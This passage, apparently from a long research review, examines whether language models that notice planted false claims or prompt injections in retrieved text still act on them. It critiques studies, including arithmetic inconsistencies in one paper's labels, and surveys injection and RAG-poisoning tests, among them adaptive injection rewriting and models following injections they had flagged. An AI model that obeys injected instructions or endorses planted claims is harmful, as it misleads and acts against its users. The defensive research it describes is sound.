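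The tables also give two different danger rates for Mistral-7B under the baseline prompt. One appendix table lists 33% instead of 18%, although both figures supposedly average over the same timings and seeds. If 33% were correct, Skeptical would greatly reduce the danger rate instead of slightly increasing it. The breakdown by timing supports 18%.

The most consistent result in the table is the success of Uncertainty-OK with Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-14B, a larger and better judge whose agreement with the humans reached a kappa of 0.38, found a drop from 45% to 28%. The rate in the human labels also fell, from 15% to 8%, though the sample was small. The improvement did not come from more frequent refusals.

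The Uncertainty-OK prompt tells the model not to give a definite answer when it finds a conflict. The Skeptical prompt tells the model to be vigilant but doesn't specify what to do about a conflict. Connecting the flag to an action helped Qwen2.5-7B but not Llama-3-8B, and a model may still not follow such an instruction.

### Larger models, and GPT-4o

Within the Qwen2.5 family, the reported danger rate rose with size, from 55% at 1.5B to 67% at 7B, 88% at 14B and 94% at 32B. Yu and colleagues conclude that the gap widens with scale. This would be unwelcome, since developers might otherwise expect the problem to shrink as models become more capable.

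But the 3B judge rated the 1.5B and 7B models, while a 7B judge rated the 32B model. On the 194 answers that humans had also labelled, the 7B judge rated 55% dangerous and the 3B judge only 41%, so part of the rise from 67% to 94% may come from the change of judge. The human labels show a much flatter trend, with danger rates of 18%, 15%, 22% and 24% from the smallest model to the largest. With only 25 answers per model, the difference between 15% and 24% is about two answers.

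GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini almost never gave dangerous advice under the baseline prompt. The judge flagged at most 0.5% of their final-turn answers, or one run in 216. This was the same unreliable 3B judge used for the Qwen models, so its tendency to flag safe answers can't fully explain the difference between the two groups. The comparison isn't exact, though, because the commercial models had a limit of 200 tokens, which gave them more room to finish their answers.

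Yu and colleagues nevertheless describe these models as replicating the core pattern, because Reconcile-First raised the danger rate to 39% for GPT-4o-mini and 7% for GPT-4o. The same prompt produced the apparent increase for Mistral-7B that the human labels did not confirm. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the size of the effect in the GPT models uncertain, though they think its direction is probably real. It may be, but the most capable models in the experiment gave safe advice unless prompted to reconcile the evidence.

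### Evidence from inside the models

Yu and colleagues argue that the model represents the danger and attends to the contradiction, so the failure probably occurs when it chooses what to recommend. They call this a failure of action selection and offer three kinds of evidence for it.

The first comes from probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a label from a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. Yu and colleagues trained a probe on the hidden state of the last token at the third turn to predict whether the fourth answer would be dangerous. They used 200 runs of Qwen2.5-7B, half of them dangerous, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. At the best layer, the probe's accuracy was 64.5%.

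They read this as "representation without utilization": the model holds information about the danger but fails to use it. But *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows that a probe can beat chance even when the concept it is meant to detect is absent from the hidden states, provided that a correlated feature is present. The topic is an obvious candidate here. If the judge flags answers about cryptocurrency more often than answers about vitamin D, a probe that detects the topic will predict danger better than chance.

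The location of the signal makes the paper's interpretation less likely. The third-turn states had their clearest advantage over the fourth-turn states at layer 0, the start of the network, and the signal faded in deeper layers. Yu and colleagues interpret the fading as information that never reaches the layers responsible for action. But early layers mostly carry information about which word is present. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models, including Qwen2.5-7B, and found that a word's identity is easy to read from early layers and harder to read from deeper ones. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, also found token identity most readable in the earliest layers, although in their models its readability partly recovered in later layers.

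A probe peak at layer 0 may therefore reflect the wording of the text, or even just whether the last token was a full stop or a word where the 120-token limit cut off the answer.

Signals of real conflict tend to appear deeper in the model. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, trained probes on Llama3-8B to detect when a document contradicted what the model had learned in training. The probes' accuracy was at chance in the early layers, began to rise at about layer 8, and peaked at about 90% at layer 14. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 7B models that reason about images as well as text, with the best detection in layers 15–22. These probes predicted conflict, whereas the probe in Yu and colleagues' experiment predicted dangerous advice. Still,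 if the danger probe were detecting an understanding of the contradiction, it would probably work best in the middle layers too.

A better probe also wouldn't settle whether the model uses the information. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, identifies this as a main limitation of the method, because the probe is separate from the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that later layers may never use the property that a probe decodes. Yu and colleagues propose something close to this, but their experiment can't distinguish danger information that the model ignores from a feature that only correlates with danger.

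Yu and colleagues' second kind of evidence comes from attention weights. One explanation of the gap is dilution, in which new documents draw attention away from the contradiction. To test this, they compared 50 dangerous and 50 safe runs, measuring how much attention the final answer gave to words such as "however" and "conflicting" from the third turn, relative to that turn's other tokens. If dilution were the cause, these words would get less attention in dangerous runs, but they got two to four times more than in safe runs.

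This counts against simple dilution, but the judge's bias could also explain the pattern. An answer that discusses the conflict probably attends to words about conflict, and the judge often marks such answers as dangerous, so the same pattern would appear even if the advice were safe. A high attention weight also doesn't show how a word affected the answer, since the effect depends on the numbers the weight multiplies and on what later layers do with the result.

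The third kind of evidence is a classification of the final answers. The most common failure was pseudo-reconciliation, in which the model notes a contradiction but endorses the claim anyway, as in the vitamin D example. Its rate, as measured by the automated judge, rose from 57% at 1.5B parameters to 100% at 32B. The classification describes the behaviour to be explained, so it can't also be used to identify the cause.

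All three analyses are correlational, as Yu and colleagues say. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by intervening in the network. One such intervention is activation patching, in which a researcher copies part of the hidden state from a run that ended safely into one that ended dangerously and checks whether the advice changes. If patching a particular set of layers reliably made the advice safe, that would be evidence about where the failure occurs. Yu and colleagues list activation patching as future work, along with training models to act on the contradictions they acknowledge.

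### Human labels that don't add up

Because the automated judge is so unreliable, the findings depend heavily on the human labels. Yu and colleagues use a larger set of 450 labelled responses to confirm that acknowledging a contradiction is unrelated to giving dangerous advice, that prompts affect models differently, and that pseudo-reconciliation is more common in larger models. But several of the published rates are impossible given the stated number of responses.

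*The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) proposed this arithmetic check for psychology papers that report averages of whole-number scores. In a sample of 50 answers, the number of dangerous ones must be a whole number, so the danger rate must be a multiple of 2%. A rate of 15% is impossible because it would require 7.5 dangerous answers.

For the comparison of acknowledging and non-acknowledging answers, the researchers say they sampled 50 response pairs from each model:

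| Model | Acknowledged | Dangerous | Dangerous among those that acknowledged | Nearest possible rates for the last figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22% (11 of 50) | 18% (9 of 50) | 19.0% | 18.2% or 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28% (14 of 50) | 15% (7.5 of 50) | 13.6% | 7.1% or 14.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 8% (4 of 50) | 6% (3 of 50) | 6.3% | 0% or 25% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14% (7 of 50) | 11% (5.5 of 50) | 9.1% | 0% or 14.3% |

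Mistral-7B is the clearest case. Four of its answers acknowledged the conflict, so the danger rate among them must be a multiple of 25% and cannot be 6.3%.

*Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) warns that a failed check doesn't prove fabrication, since averaged ratings or a wrong sample size can make legitimate figures look impossible. Two people annotated these responses, and counting their labels separately would give 100 observations per model. That would explain the 15% and the 11%, but none of the four rates among acknowledging answers. Some unstated weighting of the responses might explain those four.

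The human labels for the prompt experiment have the same problem. With 25 responses per condition, rates must be multiples of 4%, but the table includes 5%, 10% and 13%. Counting both annotators' labels would make 10% possible, but not 5% or 13%.

The table on model size has figures that conflict, and rounding can't explain the conflict. For Qwen2.5-32B, it lists an acknowledgement rate of 28% and a danger rate of 24%. Even if every dangerous answer followed an acknowledgement, at most 24/28, or 86%, of the conversations with an acknowledgement could have ended dangerously, but the table lists 91%, or 10 out of 11. Those ten dangerous answers also exceed the total, since 24% of the stated 25 responses is six.

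The conflict that matters most for the monitoring-control gap is in the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The share of acknowledging conversations that ended in dangerous advice is 13.6% in one table, while what looks like the same quantity is 53.8% in another. Both tables have the same overall rates of acknowledgement (28%) and danger (15%), so they can't both be right unless they measure different things. If 13.6% is right, conversations with an acknowledgement were about as likely as the others to end in dangerous advice. If 53.8% is right, practically all of the dangerous answers came after an acknowledgement, which was therefore a strong warning sign.

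The problem affects only part of the paper. All 30 automated rates in the prompt experiment correspond to whole numbers of runs out of 216, which would be very unlikely if the rates were arbitrary. The model-by-model rates in the first set of 194 human labels are also arithmetically possible. The main automated results therefore look like real counts, even though the automated judge was poor.

### What survives the checks

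Small open models gave dangerous advice fairly often in these conversations. In the first set of human labels, annotators found it in 25 of 148 answers (17%) from the four main models. It is unclear how much of it was due to the planted sentences, because there was no comparison without them.

It also seems likely that some of these answers were flagged endorsements. Annotators reported them in all four sizes of Qwen2.5, and even a few would show that acknowledging a contradiction doesn't guarantee safe advice. How often this happens is unknown because the relevant figures contradict each other. The claims that acknowledgement is unrelated to safety, that the gap widens with model size, and that the gap originates in action selection all need better evidence.

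The prompt experiment supports the more limited claim that developers can't assume a model will give safer advice if they make it mention conflicts. Qwen2.5-7B acknowledged conflict in 91% of runs under the Source-Aware prompt and 87% under the Uncertainty-OK prompt, yet the same judge rated 64% of its answers dangerous under the first prompt and 35% under the second.

For the comparison with computer security, the experiment provides some evidence that nothing forces a model to heed its own flag when it answers. It provides much weaker evidence that the flag is a detection, because the user had already pointed out the contradiction. A stronger test would let the model find the conflict by itself, include runs without planted text, and check whether the final answer repeats the specific false claim.

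## Other tests of whether a model that detects an attack resists it

In the vitamin D conversations, the user pointed out the conflict, so the models had little left to detect. Several other experiments test what a model does when it has to find the problem itself, whether that is a false claim or an injected instruction. They also differ in whether the model flags the problem in the same call as its answer or in a separate one, where a call is one request to the model with its own prompt. A flag from a separate call shows that the model can recognise the attack when asked to look for one, but not that it noticed anything while writing the answer.

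### Two prompts that tell the model to check the documents

*Cordon-MAS* mainly proposes a way to keep untrusted text from the model that writes the answer. In the same paper, Yu and colleagues also tested two simpler defences that change only the prompts. They tested both with DeepSeek-Chat on 50 questions from Natural Questions and 50 from SciFact, a set of scientific claims to verify, with documents planted to support a false claim.

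CoT-Detect uses a single call, with a prompt that instructs the model to check the documents for contradictions, ignore suspicious information, and lean towards "I don't know" when the documents conflict. Danger Evaluator uses two calls. In the first, the model classifies the whole set of documents as dangerous or safe. In the second, it answers from the documents if they are safe or from its own knowledge if they are dangerous.

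| Defence | Attack success, SciFact | Attack success, Natural Questions | Mean | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 14% | 34% | 0% |
| CoT-Detect | 40% | 8% | 24% | 82% |
| Danger Evaluator | 14% | 6% | 10% | 36% |

Yu and colleagues take the 24% as direct confirmation of the monitoring-control gap, because the model endorsed the planted claims "despite detecting contradictions in its reasoning traces". They don't report how many of the 24 endorsing answers came after the model had found a contradiction. If it found none in those cases, they were missed detections, like an attack that matches no signature.

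In the CoT-Detect row, the rates of endorsement (24%) and of "I don't know" answers (82%) also add up to 106%, so at least 6% of answers would have to be both. That overlap is hard to explain, because the instructions for the human annotators who checked the automated judge count a plain "I don't know" as rejecting the claim. Perhaps some answers included both the false claim and "I don't know", or perhaps the 82% covers only Natural Questions, where the endorsement rate was 8%.

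If the 82% is roughly right, it is evidence against a large gap between detecting an attack and resisting it. The prompt told the model what to do about a contradiction, and the model seems to have done it most of the time. Yu and colleagues complain that the model was too cautious and declined to answer even when genuine evidence was available.

The fall from 34% to 24% also amounts to only ten questions, and the baseline is unstable. Other tables in the paper give 62% and 43% for undefended RAG on SciFact instead of 54%, supposedly with the same model and random seed. In the table that gives 43%, undefended RAG averages 23.5% over the two datasets, about the same as CoT-Detect.

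The fall to 10% with Danger Evaluator is harder to attribute to chance. In this defence, the model's verdict leads to a fixed change in the material it answers from, which makes the defence a bit more like an in-line sensor than an alarm. The resemblance is closer if the software removes the dangerous documents from the second prompt than if it just tells the model to ignore them, but the description doesn't make clear which it does. Yu and colleagues also don't separate the remaining endorsements by whether the model had classified the documents as safe or dangerous, and only those where it had classified them as dangerous would be evidence of a gap between detecting an attack and resisting it.

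### Injections that a model flags in one test and follows in another

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the largest test in *BrowseSafe++*. They collected web pages containing injected instructions, most of them found on live websites, and made a clean copy of each page as a control. They gave 9,175 of these pairs to a range of models in two separate tests.

In the detection test, the prompt casts the model as a security classifier and asks whether the page contains an injection. In the task test, the model is a browsing assistant with tools for sending e-mail and submitting forms. It reads the attacked page and carries out an ordinary request from the user. Another model, GPT-5.4, then judges whether the assistant followed the injection.

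Fifteen models took both tests. They followed injections in 11,035 cases, and in 8,182 of these (74.15%) the same model had flagged the injection in its detection test. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model can detect an injection without resisting it.

The conclusion is right, but the 74% is weak evidence for it, because that figure depends heavily on how many attacks the models flag overall. Suppose a model reads 1,000 pages that each contain an injection, flags 800 of the injections and follows 100. If flagging and following are unrelated, about 80 of the 100 followed injections will be flagged, because 80% of all the injections are flagged. The model then follows 10% of the injections it flags (80 of 800) and 10% of those it misses (20 of 200).

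Now suppose that only 20 of the 100 followed injections were flagged. The model would be following 2.5% of the injections it flags and 40% of those it misses, so recognising an attack would go with much better resistance. In general,

P(flagged | followed) / P(flagged) = P(followed | flagged) / P(followed)

so the 74% has to be compared with the share of all attacks that the models flag.

That share follows from the published accuracy and false alarm rates. Half of the pages in the detection test contain an injection, so

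share of attacks flagged = 2 × accuracy − 1 + false alarm rate

For GPT-5.5, this gives 2 × 0.880 − 1 + 0.212, or 97%. The average over the fifteen models is about 78%. Models had therefore flagged the injections they followed at almost the same rate (74%) as injections in general (78%).

Even this comparison is rough because it pools very different models. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model, flags only 16% of attacks, and on 19% of pages it both misses the injection and follows it. It probably accounts for more than half of the injections that models followed without flagging. Without Llama, the 74% would rise to about 85%, close to the other fourteen models' average detection rate of 83%. So the headline figure mostly reflects how good the models are at detection.

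The breakdown by model is more useful. The last column below shows the share of pages where the model both flagged and followed the injection, divided by the share of attacks it flagged. This ratio is approximate because the two published figures cover slightly different sets of pages.

| Model | Attacks flagged | Flagged and followed, share of attacked pages | Followed, among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
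| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 1.6% | 2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 2.0% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 2.9% | 3% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 93% | 6.1% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 89% | 12.7% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 15.8% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98% | 19.7% | 20% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 recognise almost the same share of attacks, but Sonnet 5 follows about ten times as many of those it recognises. This is much better evidence than the headline figure of 74% that detecting an attack and resisting it are different abilities. The headline figure can be high simply because a model misses few attacks. Sonnet 5 misses only 2%, so even if it followed all of those, it would have flagged at least 91% of the injections it followed.

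The judge counts any movement towards the injected instruction as "following" it. This includes adopting a tone, language or topic that only the injection asked for, and attempting a tool call, even if the call has no effect. By a stricter measure, which counts only attacks that achieve the attacker's goal, the original injections succeeded against Sonnet 5 on 2% of 1,024 tasks.

The ranking also changes when the attacker can adapt. Chen and colleagues built a program that rewrites a failed injection using the agent's response, for up to 64 attempts. Success against Sonnet 5 rose to 31%, but against GPT-5.5 it rose from 0.5% to 65%. A model that rarely follows a fixed injection may still follow one that is worded differently.

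There are two reasons not to treat these results as a direct measurement of the monitoring-control gap. First, the flag comes from a separate call in which the model's only job is to look for attacks. In the task call, the prompt tells the model to carry out every step itself without pausing for confirmation, and the model may never have considered whether the page was hostile. Second, the poison is a command, which a model can refuse as a matter of policy, so a low rate of following injections doesn't imply that the model would reject a false claim about vitamin D.

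Whether a model detects an injection also depends on the format of the page it reads. Chen and colleagues produced four views of each page: the HTML code, a simplified text format called Markdown, a screenshot, and the accessibility tree (an outline that browsers build for screen readers). They checked that the injection was still present in all four. GPT-OSS 20B flagged 74% of attacks in its best text view, and 88% in at least one of the three text views. GPT-5.4 nano classified 75% of pages correctly from accessibility trees and 59% from screenshots, where guessing would give 50%.

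In Markdown, detection fell by 14–16 percentage points for injections that assigned the model a new role, advertised extra tools or tried to override the user's preferences, but by only 4 points for direct orders to ignore previous instructions.

The tests of flagging and following both used Markdown, so page format can't explain why models followed injections they had flagged. But if detection changes this much when only the format changes, it may also change when a model is prompted to complete a task instead of giving a security verdict.

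### False premises in questions about the news

In one study, the flag and the answer do come from the same call. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote questions that each got one detail of a BBC story from February 2026 wrong. For example, one article described the nine people killed in an avalanche, but the question asked about the make-up of the group of six survivors. Each question had five substantive options and a sixth, "Insufficient information to answer". The chatbots could search the web.

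The researchers scored each chatbot on 100 questions, recording whether its reasoning explicitly flagged or corrected the false premise and whether its final choice was right.

| Chatbot | Flagged the false premise | Chose the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

These totals show that flagging a premise and answering correctly did not always go together. Claude flagged 78 premises but got only 46 answers right, so on at least 32 questions it flagged the premise and still chose a wrong answer. Grok got 70 right but flagged only 59, so on at least 11 it chose correctly without flagging the premise. Suzgun and colleagues attribute Grok's correct answers to its search, which often found the right facts whether or not the model had recognised the trick. GPT-5 did badly on both measures.

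The wrong answers after a flag look like the monitoring-control gap, but some may be fairly harmless. One question credited the Heritage Foundation with a 53% figure that the article had credited to another organisation. A chatbot that pointed this out and then selected "53%" would presumably count as flagging the false premise and answering wrongly, even though a user who read the whole response would be well informed.

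The setting also differs from poisoned retrieval because the falsehood is in the user's question, and the retrieved pages are mostly genuine reporting that could correct it. In a poisoned RAG system, the falsehood comes from the retrieved text, so better search might just find more of it. The study tested four models on 100 questions each, which is enough to show that a model can have one of the two abilities without the other, but gives only a rough idea of how often this happens.

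### Newer models and false claims in retrieved text

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of recent models with false claims. Deep research agents plan a series of searches, read the results and write a long report. Zhu and colleagues tested two open-source agent programs, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. For each of 100 research tasks, the researchers chose a false conclusion and generated documents supporting it.

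The researchers kept a document only if five models with web search, including the three that ran the agents, all classified it as misleading. Yet when they put one such document among the search results, the final report endorsed the false conclusion in 54.7% of cases on average, compared with none without a planted document. The measurement is far better than in the vitamin D experiment, because a report counted only if it adopted the false conclusion as its own, and the automated judge agreed with human labels on 99.7% of 300 reports.

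The filter also avoids the problem with the 74% in *BrowseSafe++*. The agent's own model had flagged every planted document, so the share flagged among all attacks is 100% by design. The result therefore shows that an agent can adopt a claim that its underlying model can identify as false.

It does not show that the agents knew the claim was false when they wrote their reports. The verifying models had a single document to check and could search for evidence about it, while the agents had a whole report to research and no particular reason to doubt that document. The agents may have failed because they never checked it.

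The effect of timing fits this explanation. Agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the planted documents arrived before the research began, and in 85.5% when they arrived just before the agent wrote up its findings. Later research probably corrected some of the early errors, but agents did no further research after the late documents arrived.

Zhu and colleagues also told the agents to treat retrieved information as unverified until they had corroborated it. For DeerFlow, this cut adoption from 60–76% to 37–57%, depending on the model. Having the same model check the finished report claim by claim, without that instruction, cut it to 20–58%. Using both defences gave 15–62%, and for Intern-S1-Pro adoption was higher with both than with either alone. The checker searched the same collection as the original agent, including the planted documents, so it could find them again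 and accept them.

Google's commercial system, Gemini Deep Research, adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when one document was planted and in 54% when three were. The rate was 8% when the three documents came from sources with little apparent authority.

Software can also flag the claim. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) had Claude Opus 5 look up an item's colour code, with the option to abstain. When the retrieved record contained a false code, the model gave that code in 14 of 24 trials. When the software added metadata marking the record as "unchecked", along with other cautions, the model gave the false code in 15 of 24.

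The warning's effect has to be measured on both false and true records, because the model had no way to tell them apart. The warning appears to have done nothing if only false records are counted, but with true records, the model's use of the code fell from 11 of 12 trials to 3 of 12. Over all 36 trials, the model relied on the record 25 times without the warning and 18 times with it. The warning may have made the model somewhat more cautious, though a difference of seven could easily be chance. When Bronder repeated the version without the warning four days later, the number of false codes fell from 14 to 7 for no known reason.

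In a separate run, Bronder gave the model a tool for checking the code against a reliable source. The model used it in all 96 trials and never gave a false code. Other details of the prompt also differed, so the tool may not fully explain the result. Still, unlike a warning to be careful, the tool gave the model a way to find the right answer.

Some models make the opposite mistake and let suspicion affect their output too much. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), Claude Sonnet had to report what documents claimed. When a claim in an official-sounding document conflicted with the model's own view, Claude failed to report it faithfully about a third of the time. When it reasoned step by step, it reported only 10% of such documents faithfully and often treated the source as a parody or thought experiment. It faithfully reported only 42% of documents that made correct but counterintuitive claims.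 The model's doubts changed what it wrote, so the monitoring-control gap can't be a general law about language models.

More capable models may get better at handling some kinds of false claim but not others. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, up to GPT-5, questions with numerical answers. They then told each model that a named news site had given a different number and asked what it thought now. Newer and larger models were better at moving towards claims that were closer to the truth, but no better at giving more weight to reliable sources. If that pattern holds, more capable models should do better with claims about vitamin D, which models already know a lot about, but improve much less with claims about an invented product or a clinic's own records, where they may have only the source to judge by.

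Whether the strongest models still fail to resist attacks they can detect depends on the kind of attack. For fixed injected instructions, the gap is nearly closed in GPT-6 Astra, which follows about 2% of those it can recognise, but not in Claude Fable 5.1, which follows about 14% on the same broad measure. Both models date from September 2026. For false claims, agents built on models from earlier in 2026 still adopt conclusions that those models can identify as false. No published test seems to have given a model as recent as GPT-6 Astra false claims in retrieved text and recorded whether it both flags and endorses them in one answer. *Beyond Belief* (2026) has a suitable design for the related case of actions. It records whether a model judges a false operational notice to be credible, then whether the model uses its tools to act on the same notice.

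The table sets these tests beside the vitamin D experiment.

| Study | Poison | Flag | Same call as the answer? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, *Detecting Is Not Resolving* | False claims | Words such as "however" in the model's answer | No, one turn earlier in the same conversation | No clear link between acknowledgement and safer advice, but poor measurements of both |
| Yu and colleagues, *Cordon-MAS*, CoT-Detect | False claims | Contradictions found while reasoning | Yes | Attack success 34% → 24%; no count of endorsing answers that had flagged a conflict |
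| Yu and colleagues, *Cordon-MAS*, Danger Evaluator | False claims | Verdict on the set of documents | No | Attack success 34% → 10% |
| Chen and colleagues | Injected instructions | Verdict on the page | No | Seven recent models followed 2–20% of the injections they had flagged |
| Suzgun and colleagues | False premise in the user's question | Correction in the model's reasoning | Yes | Claude 4.5 Sonnet flagged 78% and got 46% right; Grok 4 flagged 59% and got 70% right |
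| Zhu and colleagues | False claims | Verdict on the document, with web search | No | One flagged document led 54.7% of reports to endorse its conclusion |
| Bronder | False record | "Unchecked" label added by software | Yes | Claude Opus 5 relied on 25 of 36 records without the label and 18 of 36 with it |
| *Emergent Unfaithfulness* | Documents with claims the model doubts | Suspicion in the model's reasoning | Yes | Claude Sonnet often misreported the documents, including correct ones |

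## Why noticing a contradiction is not the same as detecting an intrusion

The second step of the comparison treats a model's flag as a detection. This is roughly right for injected instructions, because a model that flags one has identified a particular passage that breaks the rule against commands in retrieved text. When a model flags a false claim, it often notes only that the sources conflict, without establishing which source is wrong or whether anyone planted it.

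### What an alarm identifies

A signature alarm identifies a packet and the attack pattern it matches, while an anomaly alarm identifies an event and the profile it departs from, as with the clerk's 500 records. Either alarm can be false, but each singles out an event to investigate or block.

A contradiction is a relation between two texts. Let A be "10,000 IU a day carries no risk" and B be "10,000 IU a day can damage the kidneys". A model that notices the conflict has established only

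not (A and B)

which means that at least one of them is false. The relation is symmetric, so it gives no reason to reject A rather than B. Software that blocked text because of this flag alone would have to block both documents, including the warning about kidney damage.

Signals inside the model can have the same limitation. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) replaced key entities in passages to make the passages contradict what models had learned, then probed the models' hidden states. These differed clearly from the hidden states for passages that agreed with what the models had learned. The replacements were false, but a correct passage could contradict an out-of-date model in the same way, so the signal is evidence of disagreement rather than falsehood. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) looks for a "conflict" state in a model's activations before it answers, but that label also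 covers disagreement between sources and does not identify the false one.

### Hard cases

Honest sources often disagree. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had expert annotators judge whether the Google results for each of 458 queries gave different answers and, if so, why. The answers differed for 297 queries. Annotators classified 115 of these as having different but compatible answers, 115 as reflecting conflicting opinions or research findings, 62 as involving outdated information and only 5 as involving misinformation. The researchers chose queries that were likely to produce conflicts, so these counts don't show how common each cause is in ordinary searches, but they do show that a contradiction can have several innocent explanations.

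The right answer depends on the explanation, and a simple rule that works in one case can fail in another:

| Retrieved text | Appropriate answer | A rule that can fail |
|---|---|---|
| An old guideline and its replacement | Follow the new guideline | Believe the majority, since more pages may repeat the old one |
| Two honest studies with different results | Report both | Reject one side of every conflict |
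| Many pages with a common error and one that corrects it | Follow the correction | Reject the page that departs from the rest |
| A planted page about an invented product | Don't endorse its claims | Look for contradictions |

A system could handle the old guideline by preferring newer sources, but attackers can make their documents look new. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, removed the publication dates from search results and found no significant change in how accurately Gemini 3.8 Flash and 11 specialised classifiers identified the type of conflict. They infer that the models recognise outdated pages from their content, including phrases such as "former" and "as of". An attacker can write such phrases into a planted page.

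Telling a model to prefer recent documents may also backfire. Yu and colleagues report that with their Source-Aware prompt, Qwen2.5-32B deferred to recently retrieved documents even when those documents cited invented authorities. The evidence is weak, because their judge was unreliable and rated fewer answers dangerous with the prompt (89%) than without it (94%).

Cattan and colleagues give, as one example of conflicting research, the question of whether fasting helps people with diabetes. Some sources cite small studies in which patients lost weight and needed less insulin, while another advises people with diabetes against fasting. A system that treated this disagreement as an attack and removed one side would leave the user worse informed.

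A correction can look more suspicious than the error it corrects. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, use the common belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis as an example. If nine retrieved pages repeat the belief and one debunks it, the accurate page is the one that looks anomalous.

If a planted page contradicts no other document, the model has no conflict between sources to notice. Chen, Qian and colleagues tested something close to this by giving Gemini 2.5 Flash a popular misconception as the only context for each of 500 questions. It answered 15% correctly. They didn't test the same questions without the misconception, so it's unclear how much the misconception lowered the score. Prompting the model to compare the text with its own knowledge raised the score to 62%, but that can't help when a page describes an invented product,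 because the model has no information about it. An attacker can also plant several pages that support one another.

One set of documents can contain several kinds of disagreement. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, built 500 queries with an average of 5.5 documents each, mixing ambiguity, misinformation and irrelevant text. In one example, the documents give Michael Jordan's year of birth as 1963, 1956 and 1998. The basketball player was born in 1963 and a professor with the same name in 1956, while 1998 comes from a doctored document. Both 1956 and 1998 contradict 1963, but a good answer includes 1956 and leaves out 1998.

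Wang and colleagues counted a response as correct only if it included every valid answer and no planted one. Llama 3.3 70B managed this on 32.6% of queries when it read all the documents together. In their own method, each document goes to a separate copy of the model, the copies debate for up to three rounds, and an aggregator combines their answers. The method raised the score only to 34.4%. Newer models probably do better.

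Even a recent model can notice a difference between sources and misjudge its cause. Khatri and colleagues took 96 queries whose sources agreed and rewrote one source for each query to give a plausible wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash reported a difference in 69 cases but attributed it to misinformation in only 50. In the other 19, it chose an innocent explanation. On the unaltered copies, it reported a difference in 24 cases and attributed it to misinformation in 3.

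Noticing a difference was about 3 times as common with a planted source as without one (69 against 24), while a verdict of misinformation was about 17 times as common (50 against 3). The verdict is therefore much closer to an intrusion alarm, although it still doesn't identify which source is false.

### Why a monitor can't check for truth

Better detectors would help, but no monitor can establish that an answer is true just by watching the system produce it. In Schneider's theory, a monitor can enforce a policy only if each run σ can be checked by itself, with a function ok(σ). For a RAG system, σ consists of the question, the retrieved documents and everything the model writes. Whether the answer is true also depends on the state of the world, w, so the condition has the form true(σ, w).

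Suppose a user asks for the Olympic record in the men's 100 metres on two consecutive days, and an athlete breaks the record in between. The system retrieves the same documents and gives the same answer both times, so the first answer is true and the second is false. Since the two runs are identical, a monitor that has access only to the run has to allow both or block both.

A monitor with more power over the output, like Ligatti and colleagues' edit automata, wouldn't solve this, because it would still lack the necessary information. A reference monitor can't check a payroll clerk's honesty either, so it checks permissions. The natural objection to the argument from Schneider is that a RAG designer could likewise replace the check for truth with a rule about trusted references or sources.

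### Trusted references and source rankings

This works well when a suitable reference exists. A clinic could keep a table of maximum doses and have software withhold any answer that recommends more. If the software can reliably extract the dose from the answer, staying within the maximum is a safety property, and the alarm identifies the sentence and the rule it breaks. The premise that a flag is a detection would then be true.

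The difficulty is that someone has to anticipate the questions, compile the table and keep it current. That is practical for drug doses or a shop's prices, but people often use retrieval for questions that no such table covers.

A broader rule could use provenance, the record of where each document came from, and prefer the more trusted source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) give good reasons in *Whose Facts Win?* not to let the model rank the sources. They showed 13 open models pairs of tables about fictional people, places and products. The tables in each pair differed in one detail and were attributed to different made-up sources. Overall, the models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media accounts.

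But when the researchers showed a social media account's table twice, all 13 models favoured its version over the government's. The second copy added no evidence. Telling the models to ignore repetition when choosing helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning one small model and prompting it to consider credibility cut the effect of repetition by up to 79%.

Software outside the model could strictly apply a ranking of sources and ignore repetition. This rule is enforceable, but it would accept a false statement from a government agency over a correct one from a blog. Schuster and colleagues note that no ranking is perfect for all contexts. The rule also would not stop someone with permission to edit the clinic's wiki from adding a false document, because the document would have the right provenance.

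So the objection holds for narrow subjects where a designer can specify in advance what counts as authoritative, but on the open web a contradiction is usually only a reason to investigate.

### When a document contradicts what the model knows

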